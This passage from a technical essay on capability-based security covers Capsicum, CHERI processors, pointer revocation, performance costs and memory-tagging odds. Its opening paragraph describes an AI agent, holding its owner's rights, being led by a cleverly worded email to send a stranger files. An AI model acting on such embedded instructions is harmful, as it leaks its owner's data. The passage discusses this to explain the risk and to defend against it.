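In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep argues that AI agents will create many more confused deputies. An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's rights to files and payments has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. The owner could limit the danger by giving the agent access to just one folder for a single task. But if the task includes answering the email, a cleverly worded message might still get the agent to send the stranger something from that folder.

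### Reducing authority at several levels

The access matrix also gives a rough way to picture how much least authority helps. Suppose Alice uses three programs, and each needs one of her files:

| | Mail archive | Accounts | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | read, write | | |
| Spreadsheet | | read, write | |
| Solitaire | | | write |

If every program runs with all of Alice's rights, all nine cells are filled, but under least authority only three are. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro suggest imagining each row's height as the chance that an attacker takes over the program, and each column's width as the damage the attacker could then do to the file. The filled area then represents the expected damage.

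Miller and his co-authors apply this at four levels: the people in an organisation, the programs each person runs, the modules inside each program and the objects inside each module. Each filled cell contains a smaller table. For instance, within the mail program's cell, the module that displays pictures needs the picture it is displaying but not the rest of the archive. They claim that the reductions at each level multiply. If designers can remove two thirds of the filled area at each level, the share left after four levels is (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2 per cent.

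The multiplication stops at old software that nobody can divide into modules with separate rights. If the spreadsheet is a twenty-year-old program of this kind, Alice can run it in a *confinement box*, which gives it access only to the accounts. Her mail is then safe from the spreadsheet, but an attacker who takes over the program with a malicious file can still read or falsify all the accounts.

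Even a modest amount of old software makes a large difference. Let f be the share of the area left at each level and g the share of that remainder which belongs to old software. If R is the share of a cell that still counts as exposed after the deeper levels have done their work, the share at the level above is

f × (g + (1 − g) × R).

With f at one third and g at one fifth, four levels leave about 9.6 per cent, roughly eight times what would remain without old software. More levels would never bring the figure below 9.1 per cent. Alice can do better by running a separate copy of the spreadsheet for each set of accounts, so that one bad file exposes only one set.

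These numbers are illustrative, and Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro say that the knowledge needed to measure the real ones is mostly unobtainable. The cells also differ in value, so removing two thirds of a program's rights achieves little if most of the possible damage comes from the third it needs. An attacker who takes over the kernel fills every cell on that machine at once.

### Capsicum and the DarpaBrowser

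Designers have both added capabilities to existing systems and built new systems around them. In *Capsicum* (2010), Robert Watson, Jonathan Anderson and colleagues added them to FreeBSD, a version of Unix. They started from file descriptors, which a program can't forge and can pass to another program. But an ordinary descriptor grants too much authority, since even one opened only for reading lets a program change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 operations the program may perform.

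The program then calls the function `cap_enter`, which puts it in capability mode. From then on it can't open files by their ordinary names, contact arbitrary network addresses or interfere with other programs. It can't leave this mode, and any program it starts also runs in it. It can still use the capabilities it already has and any that another program passes to it.

A capability can also cover a directory. A program with a capability for `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` there but can't open `../etc/passwd`, where `..` means "go up one level". Capsicum forbids `..` even in paths that would end up back inside the directory, because two cooperating programs could otherwise escape by rearranging the directories while the system checks the path.

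Watson and colleagues used Capsicum to confine tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, by changing about ten lines. Confining the Chromium browser took about 100 lines, whereas another method took 22,000. System calls that use capabilities were a few per cent slower than ordinary ones, and confining the compression program gzip added a fixed 2.4 milliseconds per run. These code changes and slowdowns are small, but Chromium needed few changes partly because it was already divided into separate processes. For an undivided program, someone has to divide it and work out what each part needs. FreeBSD's large kernel also stays in the trusted computing base, so Capsicum limits what an attacker gains from a flaw in tcpdump but not from a flaw in the kernel.

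The DarpaBrowser was part of a more radical experiment. It ran on CapDesk, a desktop written in E, a programming language in which every reference to an object is a capability. The browser aimed to limit the damage from a compromised *rendering engine*, the large and error-prone part that turns a web page's code into a picture, even while the engine displayed a legitimate page. An interviewee from Google's Chrome project objected in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* that this aim makes the browser's privileged part as complex as the rendering engine, so the gain in security is unclear. The privileged part would indeed have to interpret much of the page to judge whether the engine was handling it correctly, but a simpler privileged part could still keep the engine away from the user's files. Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition*, acknowledges a DARPA-sponsored security review of E, CapDesk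 and the browser, but the prototype never faced the years of attack that a browser with millions of users has to survive.

Two later designs apply capabilities below the application level. CHERI processors enforce them in hardware, and the seL4 kernel uses them to control access to memory and other resources.

### Revocation, leaks, auditing and the burden on users

A capability can be taken back if the person who grants it plans ahead, though critics long held that this was impossible. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a printer. She can't remove a reference from Bob's program once she has given it to him, so she creates a small go-between that passes his requests to the printer, and gives him a reference to that instead. She keeps a switch that makes the go-between drop its own reference to the printer. When she uses the switch, Bob's reference becomes useless, and so does every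 copy he has passed on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro trace this method to Redell's work of 1974.

This answers the claim that revocation is impossible, but some practical problems remain. Alice has to set up the go-between before she lends the access. If she gave Bob direct access to the printer, adding a go-between later won't revoke it. With an access list, an administrator can delete Bob's name even if nobody planned for it. Neither method recovers data that Bob has already copied.

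Another objection was that capabilities spread beyond anyone's control. In 1984 Boebert described a Secret user, Alice, who has a capability to write to a Secret file and stores it in that file. Bob, who has Top Secret clearance, may read the file, so he gets the capability and uses it to copy Top Secret data into the Secret file. The attack works if a capability is just a string of bits, like a password. KeyKOS and most other capability systems store capabilities separately from ordinary data, so Bob's right to read the data doesn't let him extract the capability. Alice also can't pass him one directly unless she already has a capability that lets her send things to him. A program's owner therefore confines it by checking that none of its initial capabilities leads outside. This check doesn't cover leaks through timing, which don't involve capabilities.

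Capabilities make auditing harder. With access lists, an auditor can see who may read a file by looking at its list, but in a capability system he has to trace references through every running program. The access list is less informative than it appears, because every program Alice runs can read a file that only she may read. But it does name people, and investigators usually want a person's name after a leak. A design called Horton attaches a responsible party to each reference as programs pass it on, which restores some of this information but requires extra machinery. Organisations that need such records have good reason to keep access lists for people and use capabilities for the programs those people run.

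Least authority would also be unbearable if Alice had to approve every file a program touched. A list of rights fixed when the spreadsheet starts doesn't solve this, because nobody knows yet which file she will want. But she already chooses a file in the "Open" window, and the system can treat that choice as permission. A trusted part of the desktop displays the window and gives the spreadsheet a reference only to the file she picks. CapDesk tried this approach, and *awesome ocap*, an online list of capability projects, includes a similar present-day tool, the file chooser in Linux's XDG Desktop Portal. Alice has no extra prompts to answer, although a fraudster can still trick her into choosing the wrong file. The approach also does little to limit a backup program, which needs to read all her files.

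## How capability processors work

Capsicum limits which files and network connections a program can reach, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in how the program uses its own memory. A buffer overflow in tcpdump can still give an attacker control of every capability tcpdump holds. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) applies capabilities to memory. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have developed it since about 2010, largely with money from DARPA. On a CHERI processor, a program can't read, write or execute any memory without a capability for it. CHERI in effect gives every pointer its own version of the 1972 bounds register, which confined each program to one stretch of memory.

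### What a capability contains

On a 64-bit processor, an ordinary pointer is a 64-bit number. A CHERI capability takes up 128 bits, plus one extra bit that software can't write directly. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, describe its five fields. Suppose a program has reserved a buffer of 16 bytes (a byte is one memory cell) starting at address 4096. The capability for the buffer contains:

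| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 4096 | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | 4096 to 4112 | The memory the program may access with it (4112 is the first address outside) |
| Permissions | Read and write data | What the program may do there, which in this case doesn't include executing the contents as code |
| Object type | −1 | An ordinary capability; any other value means that it is *sealed*, so nobody can use or change it for now |
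| Validity tag | 1 | A genuine capability; 0 means that the other 128 bits are only data |

Three full 64-bit addresses and the other fields would need 256 bits. CHERI fits them into 128 because a pointer's address usually lies inside or close to the memory it refers to, so the address and its bounds begin with the same digits. For example, in decimal, if the address is 73,204,518 and the bounds are 73,204,500 and 73,204,600, the processor can store the full address and only the last three digits of each bound.

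For large objects, the format works like scientific notation and drops the final digits. A format with three digits can record an upper bound of 512 exactly, but it has to round 512,345 up to 513,000. The rounded bounds could overlap the neighbouring object. To prevent this, the *allocator*, the software that assigns memory to a program, starts large objects at round addresses and leaves padding after them.

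Compression also limits how far a pointer can move outside its bounds. C programs routinely move a pointer past the end of a buffer and bring it back before using it. CHERI allows this because it checks the bounds only when the program accesses memory. But if the pointer moves so far that the processor can no longer work out the bounds from its address, the capability becomes invalid.

The tag distinguishes a capability from 128 bits that merely look like one. Each 16-byte block of memory has its own tag, which ordinary load and store instructions can't address. Standard memory chips have no separate place for tags, so the Cambridge prototypes keep them in a reserved part of memory. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, built a simulated CHERI processor that works this way. Its tags take up about 0.78 per cent of memory, or 64 MiB on a machine with 8 GiB. A separate, much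 smaller table shows which regions contain no capabilities, so the processor can skip tag lookups there.

### Unforgeable and never wider

CHERI's guarantee depends on two rules. *Provenance validity* means that software can make a valid capability only from another valid one, using instructions designed for the purpose. *Monotonicity* means that the new capability can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the old one.

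When the machine starts, it clears every tag in memory and gives the firmware capabilities for the whole address space. The firmware derives capabilities for the boot loader, the boot loader derives them for the operating system, and the operating system derives them for applications. Each can pass on less access than it received, but never more.

Some instructions can't increase a capability's rights, whatever inputs they are given. The instruction that changes permissions, listed in slides by Moore (2024), takes the bitwise AND of the old permissions and a mask, which gives a 1 only where both have a 1. If a capability allows reading but not writing (10), even a mask of all ones (11) leaves it at 10.

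A program can, however, ask for wider bounds, so the processor has to check each request. Under the current specification, *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), the processor clears the tag on the result of such a request, which makes the result useless. In some earlier versions, the processor instead raised an exception, stopping the program and calling the operating system.

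### The 16-byte buffer under attack

Suppose the program copies 17 bytes into its 16-byte buffer. The first 16 go to addresses 4096 to 4111. For the last one, at offset 16, the processor checks that the capability has its tag, is not sealed and allows writing. It then checks the bounds. Address 4112 is outside them, so the processor raises an exception instead of writing the byte. An 8-byte write at offset 12 also fails, because its last four bytes would fall outside the buffer. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD adapted to CHERI, responds to the exception by sending the program a signal that normally ends it. An attacker can still crash the program this way, but can't overwrite the neighbouring data.

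Now suppose the program has stored the capability itself in memory, and another bug lets the attacker overwrite it with ordinary data, changing its address and bounds to those of a stored password. The processor carries out the write but clears the tag. Even if the 128 bits are identical to a real capability for the password, the processor raises an exception when the program tries to use them. Writes by devices such as network cards have to clear tags too, or an attacker could send a forged capability over the network.

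Finally, suppose the program calls a function that needs only the first 8 bytes. The program derives a capability with bounds 4096 to 4104 and passes that to the function. If the function writes at offset 8, the processor raises an exception. If the function tries to move the upper bound back to 4112, it gets a capability without a tag. Assembling the wider capability bit by bit doesn't work either, because ordinary data never has a tag.

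But the function can also use any other capability in a register or in memory that it can read, including the 16-byte capability if the caller left it there. Functions in the same program normally share a *stack*, the memory that holds data for function calls still in progress, and the stack may well contain such a capability. Narrowing therefore protects the caller against the function's mistakes, but not necessarily against a hostile function.

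The full guarantee covers every capability a piece of code has in its registers, every capability it can load using those, and so on. The code can't enlarge this set until control passes to another part of the system. Watson and his colleagues call this *reachable capability monotonicity*. It limits what an attacker can do even if he controls every instruction, provided the set contained nothing dangerous to begin with.

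### Who sets the bounds

Software sets the bounds that the processor enforces. The compiler sets them for data on the stack, the allocator for memory that a program requests as it runs, and the kernel for the large regions that it assigns to each program. If the allocator returned a capability for its whole pool of memory on every request, a program could overflow from one buffer into the next without causing an exception. The compiler, allocator and kernel are therefore all part of the trusted computing base for memory safety.

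Bounds also help the kernel. To read a file, a program gives the kernel a pointer to a buffer for the contents. A conventional kernel writes there with its own authority over all memory, so it can overwrite other data if the length is wrong, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file. A CHERI kernel can instead write through the program's capability, and the processor blocks any write past the end of the buffer.

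A program's protection also depends on how its developers compiled it. *Pure-capability* code uses capabilities for all pointers, including hidden ones such as return addresses. If an attacker overwrites a return address, this clears its tag, and the processor won't jump there. Developers can recompile most C and C++ code unchanged, but some programs need fixes. For example, a program may store a pointer in an integer of type `long`, which has room for the address but not for the bounds, permissions or tag. Pointers also double in size, which changes the layout of data in memory, so pure-capability programs and programs compiled the old way can't directly share data structures that contain pointers.

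*Hybrid* code keeps pointers as plain numbers except where a programmer marks them as capabilities. The processor checks the plain pointers against a single *default data capability*, which usually covers all of the program's memory, so it does not stop most overflows. Watson and colleagues intended this mode mainly for special cases, such as early startup and connecting old code to new code. A narrow default data capability can also confine an old library to its own region of memory, although the library can still corrupt its own data. Anyone assessing a CHERI system therefore needs to know how much of its software is pure-capability code.

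### Sealed capabilities and compartments

If code could never gain rights, one compartment could never call another that has access to something it lacks. For example, a server might have a parser, which interprets messages from the internet, and a signer, which holds a secret key. The parser must be able to request a signature without being able to read the key.

CHERI handles this with sealed capabilities. Trusted setup code makes one capability for the signer's code and another for its private data, including the key. It seals both with the same object type, say 7, and gives the pair to the parser. The parser can copy the pair, but it can't change either capability or use it to access memory. When the parser needs a signature:

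1. It executes the instruction `CInvoke` (`CCall` in earlier versions) on the sealed pair.
2. The processor checks that the two object types match.
3. The processor unseals both capabilities and jumps to the signer's code in a single step, so the parser never runs while they are unsealed.
4. The signer reads the message through a capability that the parser passed to it, and signs it.
5. The signer removes its private capabilities from the registers and returns control to the parser.

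The parser cannot combine the signer's code with its own data, because the types must match. To seal its data with type 7, the parser would need a capability that authorises sealing with that type.

Simpler cases use a *sentry*, a single sealed capability for code. A program can jump to a sentry but can't change its address, so it can enter the code only at the intended point. Rights can also increase when the processor raises an exception, because the operating system's handler then receives capabilities that the interrupted program didn't have. In all these cases, the processor starts running code at a fixed entry point as the new rights become available.

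Chromium and many other applications already isolate their components in separate processes. Conventional hardware shares memory between processes only in whole pages, commonly 4,096 bytes each, and the overhead of communication grows with the number of processes. CHERI compartments can share a single address space, so the parser can give the signer access to a 40-byte message by passing a capability for those 40 bytes. However, the compartments then stay separate only if no stray capability leads from one into the other.

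### Revoking pointers to freed memory

CHERI's two rules don't provide temporal safety, because when a program frees memory, its old capabilities for that memory keep their tags and bounds. The processor doesn't track copies of a capability, so software has to find them.

CheriBSD does this with a system called Cornucopia Reloaded. Wang, Rugg and colleagues (2026), in *CHERI-D*, describe how it works:

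1. When a program frees memory, the allocator puts it in quarantine and marks it on a map that has one bit for every 16 bytes.
2. When the quarantined memory reaches a set share of the *heap* (the memory that the allocator manages), typically 25 per cent, the system starts a sweep.
3. The sweep searches the program's memory and registers for valid capabilities, and invalidates those that point into quarantine.
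4. The allocator can then safely reuse the quarantined memory.

Tags make the search exact because they mark which values in memory are capabilities. On a conventional machine, a sweep can't distinguish the address 4096 from a price of 4096. The program can keep running during the sweep, because the hardware raises an exception if the program tries to load a capability from a page that hasn't been swept yet. The operating system then sweeps that page before the program continues.

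The allocator doesn't reuse freed memory until a sweep has removed the old capabilities to it, so they can't be used to reach whatever the program stores there next. But until the sweep finishes, the program can still use an old capability to read or change the old data in the freed memory, and an attacker may be able to exploit that.

Wang and colleagues propose closing this gap by giving each piece of allocated memory an 8-bit number and storing the same number in its capability. Freeing the memory changes its number, so an old capability stops working at once. The allocator keeps the number next to the object but outside the capability's bounds, where the program can't alter it. After 254 reuses the numbers run out and the system goes back to quarantining freed memory. The prototype caught all 2,422 cases of this kind in a standard test suite, but it covers only the heaps of ordinary programs,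 not the stack or the kernel.

### Morello, CHERI-RISC-V and CHERIoT

The CHERI project started with the MIPS instruction set but designed its rules so that engineers could add them to other instruction sets. The most powerful version is Morello, a research prototype that Arm built with Cambridge and SRI. According to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), Arm delivered it in 2021 as part of a UK government programme, Digital Security by Design. *CAPIO* (2025) reports that Morello's four cores extend Arm's Neoverse N1 server design and run at up to 2.5 GHz. Morello runs CheriBSD and a version of Linux, and can run unmodified Arm programs alongside pure-capability ones. Researchers can therefore try CHERI on large existing programs at realistic speeds.

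CHERI-RISC-V extends RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement. It comes in 32-bit and 64-bit forms and has replaced the MIPS version as the CHERI project's main reference. According to CheriBSD's guide, several open-source processor designs are available for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. People without suitable hardware can use an emulator.

Microsoft Research developed CHERIoT for *microcontrollers*, the small, cheap processors in devices such as thermostats and door locks. Its addresses have 32 bits, so a capability takes up 64 bits plus the tag. Many microcontrollers lack the hardware to keep programs in separate address spaces, so capabilities are more useful there because they can isolate compartments within a single address space. CHERIoT supports compartments and the revocation of pointers to freed memory, and it needs far less memory than Morello.

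### What the proofs cover

As with the bounds register, testing can't show that CHERI's rules hold for every possible program. *Morello-Cerise* (Hammond, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) adds that proof used to be impractical too, because commercial instruction set specifications run to tens or hundreds of thousands of lines.

The CHERI project made proof easier by writing its specifications in Sail, a programming language for describing instruction sets. Software tools translate these specifications into simulators, hardware tests and definitions for a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. So the engineers test their hardware against the same specification used in the proof.

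For CHERI-MIPS, the researchers proved reachable capability monotonicity for arbitrary code. They also proved that code without permission to access particular memory or system registers leaves them unchanged, and worked out the conditions under which a program can safely run an untrusted part in isolation. Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog, credits this proof to Kyndylan Nienhuis and lists the paper under 2020. In *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (2021), Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues then proved the same monotonicity property for Morello. Their proof applies to a translation of Arm's official specification, so it covers the design Arm used rather than a simplified model.

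Monotonicity covers a piece of code only until control passes to other code, but a compartment has to keep its data private while other code runs. Hammond and colleagues proved that Morello supports this property, which they call strong encapsulation. In one of their examples, trusted code can read and write a variable that malicious code can't access. The *Morello Cerise Artifact* (2025) acknowledges that Arm partly funded the work. The funding is little reason to doubt the deduction, since a machine checked it, but it is a reason to look at which property the researchers chose and what they assumed.

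The proofs show that the instruction set's specification obeys the rules, but a design mistake could still make a chip depart from that specification. Schmitz and colleagues cite a separate project, VeriCHERI, which verifies CHERI processors at the level of the circuit description, and *Griotte* (2026) cites a proof of capability safety for a CHERIoT processor called Ibex. Even a proof about a circuit doesn't rule out leaks through timing, or faults an attacker causes by disturbing the chip.

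The instruction-set proofs also don't show that the compiler and allocator set the right bounds, or that the kernel and the signer use their extra rights properly. An old capability for freed memory is still valid under the specification, so reusing that memory safely depends on the revocation software. In the bounds-register example, the equivalent proof would show that the processor checks every access, but not that the kernel set the register correctly.

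### What capabilities don't prevent

A program can do the wrong thing without leaving its bounds. If a bank's software adds a payment to the wrong customer's balance, it uses a valid capability to write to memory it is allowed to change. For the same reason, login bypasses like those Mythos Preview found would work just as well on Morello.

Code can also misuse authority it needs for its job. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a malicious library can escape from its compartment within a larger program. One successful escape used the *dynamic linker*, which loads libraries while a program runs and needs access to all of them. On both operating systems, certain calls to the linker let the malicious library obtain capabilities for every loaded library and for the main program. The processor did not block this because every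 capability was genuine.

Their other route used uninitialised data. A function may return and leave a capability on the stack, or a program may free memory that still contains one. If nobody clears that memory, the next code to receive it can load the old capability with its tag intact. The researchers wrote a scanner that starts from any capability the library has, searches the memory that capability covers for more, and repeats the search with each one it finds. In their final demonstration, the library obtained a private encryption key belonging to the main program.

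The attack assumes that hostile code is already running inside the program, for instance because a developer included a library that someone had tampered with. An attacker who can only send data to the program would first have to get hostile code running, and CHERI blocks the buffer overflow usually used to do that. But uninitialised memory can also expose secrets without hostile code. If a server reserves 64 bytes for a reply, fills in 20 and sends all 64, the remaining 44 may contain part of another user's password. The basic CHERI design doesn't prevent this, because every access is within bounds and the design doesn't record whether a program has written to memory since receiving it. The compiler, allocator or programmer has to clear the memory first.

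## What memory-safe hardware stops and what it costs

A processor that checks every pointer is worthwhile only if many real flaws are pointer mistakes. Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020) assessed, in theory, how CHERI would have affected the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. According to Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), bounds on every object, combined with existing defences, would have prevented about 43 per cent of these vulnerabilities with certainty. Adding temporal safety for the heap would have raised this to almost 70 per cent.

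*PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Cambridge researchers, cites the analysis with different numbers. It reports that spatial and temporal safety together would have mitigated over 55 per cent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft patched, and that another 12 per cent came from programs reading memory before writing to it. The numbers may differ because Microsoft's own figures refer to submitted vulnerabilities, not patched ones. On either count, CHERI would have missed at least three in ten vulnerabilities.

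Besides judging old bugs, Microsoft's analysts also attacked a CHERI system. They exploited two vulnerabilities on a prototype of CheriBSD running in an emulator, according to InfoconDB's listing for the 2021 conference talk *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*.

The four compartment escapes that Guzairov and colleagues published in January 2026 are a different kind of failure, because all of them require hostile code already inside the program. Their paper is strong evidence against the compartments on CheriBSD and Morello Linux, but they didn't test the memory protection itself. Some of the escapes relied on capabilities left in uncleared memory. The PoisonCap team presumes that research allocators don't clear memory because doing so takes time.

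### The FreeBSD flaw on CHERI

CheriBSD contains the same faulty file-sharing code that Mythos Preview exploited in FreeBSD, so the CHERI project could test its protection against a flaw that an AI system had found. A researcher in Cambridge's CHERI group studied the public exploits and wrote a program that attempts the first step of the attack, a buffer overflow on the stack. The processor raised an exception before the overflow could corrupt any memory.

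The attacker therefore gets a crash instead of control of the server. The faulty code runs inside the kernel, so the exception brings down the whole machine, which then restarts. In *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, Davis (2026) rates this as a drop in severity from critical to high. The crash is still a serious problem for anyone who depends on the server, because an attacker could presumably resend the message after every restart. Davis suggests that putting the faulty module in a compartment might let it fail without taking the kernel down, but the CHERI team is still researching this.

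Davis works for Capabilities Limited, a company that shares several researchers with the Cambridge group, and the CHERI Alliance published his account. The test covered only one flaw and one step of the attack, and he doesn't mention any attempt to rework the exploit for CHERI. But the result is what we'd expect from the design, because the exploit has to write past the end of a stack buffer and the compiler gives every such buffer its own bounds. Anyone with CheriBSD and the public exploits can repeat the test.

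A team at the Technical University of Munich got the same result with small test programs. They ran each kind of memory mistake 200 times, and CHERI stopped the stack overflow every time (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026, *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*).

### The cost of wider pointers

The Munich team's main aim was to measure what this protection costs. They adapted six database systems to *memory tagging*, a cheaper hardware check that compares a small label on each pointer with a label on the memory it points to. They also tried to adapt all six to CHERI, but got only four of them fully working. The CHERI tests ran on Morello and the tagging tests on a commercial Ampere server. The team compared each protected version with an unprotected one on the same machine:

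| Database | Slowdown with CHERI | Slowdown with memory tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | 5% | 1% |
| LevelDB, data in memory | 53% | 7% |
| LevelDB, data on disk | 48% | 1% |
| SQLite | Too small to measure | Too small to measure |
| LadyBugDB | Negligible | 9–14% |
| MySQL | Not ported | 6% at most |
| DuckDB | Only simple queries worked | Up to 5% on average |

The researchers put CHERI's overhead at 20 to 60 per cent, but of the four systems they could measure fully, only LevelDB is in that range. The range fits write-heavy stores better than databases in general. The researchers also had no CHERI timings for MySQL or DuckDB, and we can't assume that the systems hardest to port would run as fast as the others.

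Memory use varied just as much. Redis and LevelDB needed up to 66 per cent more memory under CHERI, while SQLite and LadyBugDB needed hardly any more.

Most of this variation comes from how many pointers a program stores. Suppose each entry in a list holds an 8-byte number and a pointer to the next entry. On a conventional machine the entry takes 16 bytes. On CHERI the pointer takes 16 bytes and has to start at an address that is a multiple of 16, so the entry grows to 32 bytes. An array of numbers doesn't grow. LevelDB uses a structure full of pointers, whereas SQLite and LadyBugDB mostly use integers to find their data.

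Larger pointers also slow a program down. The processor keeps recently used memory in a small, fast *cache*, which it fills 64 bytes at a time. Those 64 bytes hold eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities, so a program that follows many pointers waits for main memory more often. Any chip with 128-bit capabilities has this slowdown, however well it is built.

Other slowdowns may come from Morello itself. Morello can load capabilities from its cache as fast as ordinary 64-bit numbers, so checking a pointer adds little time. But it stores pairs of capabilities at half the rate of pairs of numbers, and it is slow when several threads update the same capability. A queue shared by two threads took up to 858 per cent longer. With more threads, the increase fell to 149 per cent because the threads spent more of the time waiting for one another.

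*Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) also reports that slowdowns on Morello vary widely. Many basic operations took the same time with capabilities as without. Calling a function through a capability took just under 10 per cent longer, and calling one in a shared library was much slower. The compiler also slows programs because it turns off some optimisations that assume 64-bit pointers. Engineers can probably reduce most of these slowdowns in a later chip or compiler, but measurements on Morello can't show by how much.

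### The cost of temporal safety

The database figures probably leave out the overhead of protecting freed memory. The team built its CHERI versions with a C library for Morello Linux, which doesn't support revoking old capabilities.

CheriBSD does support it, through the quarantine and sweeps of Cornucopia Reloaded. The quarantine slows programs even before a sweep begins. Allocators normally reuse the most recently freed memory first, because it is probably still in the cache. Quarantine forces them to use other memory, which the processor must fetch. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly allocated and freed a 31-byte object, quarantine without any sweeps multiplied processor cycles by 2.9 and misses in the fastest cache by about 20.

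The researchers also ran SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of programs, on a single-core prototype chip. Compared with CHERI without temporal safety, Cornucopia Reloaded slowed the programs by 13.3 per cent on average and increased traffic to main memory by 176 per cent. The design described in *PICASSO* (2026), which records in a central table which objects are still in use, slowed them by 5.8 per cent and increased traffic by 36.5 per cent. CHERI-D, the researchers' own design, stores an 8-bit number with each object. It slowed the programs by 1.6 per cent and increased traffic by 11.1 per cent.

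The worst case was omnetpp, a network simulator that allocates memory about 130 million times. Those allocations made Cornucopia Reloaded sweep memory 2,792 times, which more than doubled the running time. CHERI-D needed only 12 sweeps. However, the researchers made the sweeps share a core with the program, whereas Cornucopia Reloaded can normally run them on another core. The comparison therefore exaggerates the delay on an ordinary multi-core computer, though sweeping on another core still uses processor time and memory bandwidth.

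Averages also don't show the longest delays, which matter for servers. Wang and colleagues tested gRPC, software that servers use to send each other requests. Cornucopia Reloaded increased the 90th-percentile response time (the time within which 90 per cent of requests finished) by 89 per cent, and CHERI-D increased it by 8.3 per cent. At the 99th percentile, the increases were 279 and 190 per cent. CHERI-D did badly there because it only handles objects smaller than 4 KiB, so larger ones still caused sweeps.

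*CHERI-D Reincarnate* (Wang, Woodruff and Moore, 2026) raises that limit to 1 GiB. When an object's supply of numbers runs out, CHERI-D puts the memory in quarantine. In the new design, the allocator switches to a second place to store a number for that memory and keeps reusing the memory, while a later sweep makes the old number safe to use again. This design slowed SPEC CPU2006 by 1.7 per cent on average. It slowed SQLite by 0.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for Cornucopia Reloaded.

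The new design also fixes a security problem with using CHERI-D on several cores. Each core keeps copies of the object numbers it used recently. If one core frees an object and changes the object's number, another core may still have the old number and accept an old pointer. The fix raised the average slowdown on SPEC CPU2006 to 2.5 or 3.2 per cent, depending on the method, and the whole design added 6 to 7 per cent to the chip's logic. The tests used only two cores.

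PoisonCap, another Cambridge design, fills freed memory with special markers, and the processor raises an exception if the program tries to use that memory. It can also stop a program from reading new memory before writing to it, which basic CHERI does not. It was no slower than Cornucopia Reloaded with memory clearing switched on, but it keeps that system's quarantine and therefore most of its overhead. PoisonCap's optional check for uninitialised reads also stops existing programs that copy whole buffers, including parts they never filled.

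These results suggest that temporal safety can add very little overhead to CHERI's spatial safety. But the same research group designed CHERI-D, its successor, and PoisonCap, and tested all three on reconfigurable chips running at 25 MHz. The measurements also exclude the overhead of capabilities themselves, because the baseline was already a CHERI machine.

### Memory tagging and the odds of a guess

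Memory tagging usually adds less overhead than CHERI because pointers stay 64 bits wide. In Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), every 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag (0 to 15). Each pointer carries a tag in bits that the address doesn't need, and the processor compares the two tags on every access. If a buffer has tag 5 and the object after it has tag 9, a pointer to the buffer no longer matches once it reaches that object. When the program frees the buffer, the allocator changes the tag, so old pointers stop matching.

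The weakness is that there are only sixteen tags. If the allocator picks them at random, an attacker who points at some other object without knowing its tag gets past the check with probability 1/16. If he can make ten independent guesses, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

The attacker may not get ten guesses, because a wrong one normally crashes the program. If the operator takes the server offline after its third crash, he gets only three guesses, which give him an 18 per cent chance of success. If the server restarts automatically with new tags each time and nobody looks at the logs, he can keep trying, and on average he causes 15 crashes before he succeeds. If the tags stay the same after each restart, he can rule out each wrong guess, so ten guesses give him a 62.5 per cent chance and sixteen make success certain.

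Crashes are less of an obstacle to an attacker with many targets. If he tries one guess on each of a million phones, he gets past the check on about 62,500 of them. The crashes on the other 937,500 may alert the manufacturer, but only after the attack has happened. MTE can also run in a faster mode in which the processor reports a mismatch only when the program next calls the kernel, so a bad write goes through before anyone knows about it.

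Allocators don't have to choose tags entirely at random. The allocator the Munich team adapted for Redis gives neighbouring objects different tags, so an overflow into the next object always fails. It also reserves tag 0 for freed memory, so an old pointer to that memory always fails until the allocator reuses it. This leaves only 15 tags for memory in use, which raises the chance that a blind guess at a distant object's tag succeeds to about 1 in 15.

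Choosing memory tags by a predictable rule can be less secure than choosing them at random. If an allocator goes through the 15 tags in order each time it reuses a piece of memory, an old pointer fails for 14 reuses and works on the fifteenth. An attacker who can trigger allocations can count the reuses and use the pointer when its tag matches again. An attacker who can read the tags through some other leak doesn't have to guess.

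The Munich team measured how much of this protection a commercial machine actually provides:

| Mistake | Memory tagging | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Heap overflow into the next object | Caught | Caught |
| Stack overflow | Missed | Caught |
| Other access outside an object | Caught in 89% of runs | Caught |
| Use of freed memory | Caught in 88% of runs | Caught only with revocation |
| Reading uninitialised memory | Missed | Missed |

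With sixteen equally likely tags, tagging would have caught about 94 per cent of the accesses outside an object, slightly more than it caught in the measurements. It missed the stack overflow because ordinary Linux software tags only the heap, although Android's tools can tag the stack too.

Tagging can also slow programs down. The Ampere server has to load the existing tag before it can write to memory, and in one test this raised cache misses from 179 million to 468 million. One DuckDB query took 55 per cent longer, although the median slowdown for the others was 2 per cent.

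Microsoft has proposed combining CHERI with memory tagging. A program can't change the tag inside a CHERI capability, so an attacker can't succeed by guessing tags, and the allocator can use the tags as version numbers for each piece of memory. But 4-bit version numbers run out after about 15 reuses, compared with 254 for CHERI-D.

### Apple's version and the M5 exploit

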